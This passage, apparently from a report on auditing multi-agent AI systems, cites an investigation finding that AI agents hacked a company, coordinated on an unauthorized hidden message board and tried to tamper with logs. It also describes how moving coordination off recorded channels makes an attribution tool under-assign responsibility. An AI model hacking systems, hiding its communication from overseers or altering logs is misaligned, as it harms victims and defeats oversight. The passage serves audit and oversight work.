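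A log also covers only the channels someone thought to record. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 had coordinated over several days on an unauthorized shared "message board". In a summary with the same title, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that there were about 1,200 agents, all in separate sandboxes, and that agents tried to tamper with logs.

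Du and Chen measured how a gap of this kind affects Audita by moving 31 per cent of the agents' coordination off the recorded channel. The system missed 0.157 of the responsibility on their scale, but in 1,200 trials it never assigned anyone too much. That error is preferable if the aim is to avoid false accusations, but under a cap it is under-attribution and favours agents that communicate in secret. An auditor should therefore count the servers in the holders' accounts as well as read the messages. If an account holds 50 servers that no recorded order explains, the auditor at least knows that the log is incomplete.
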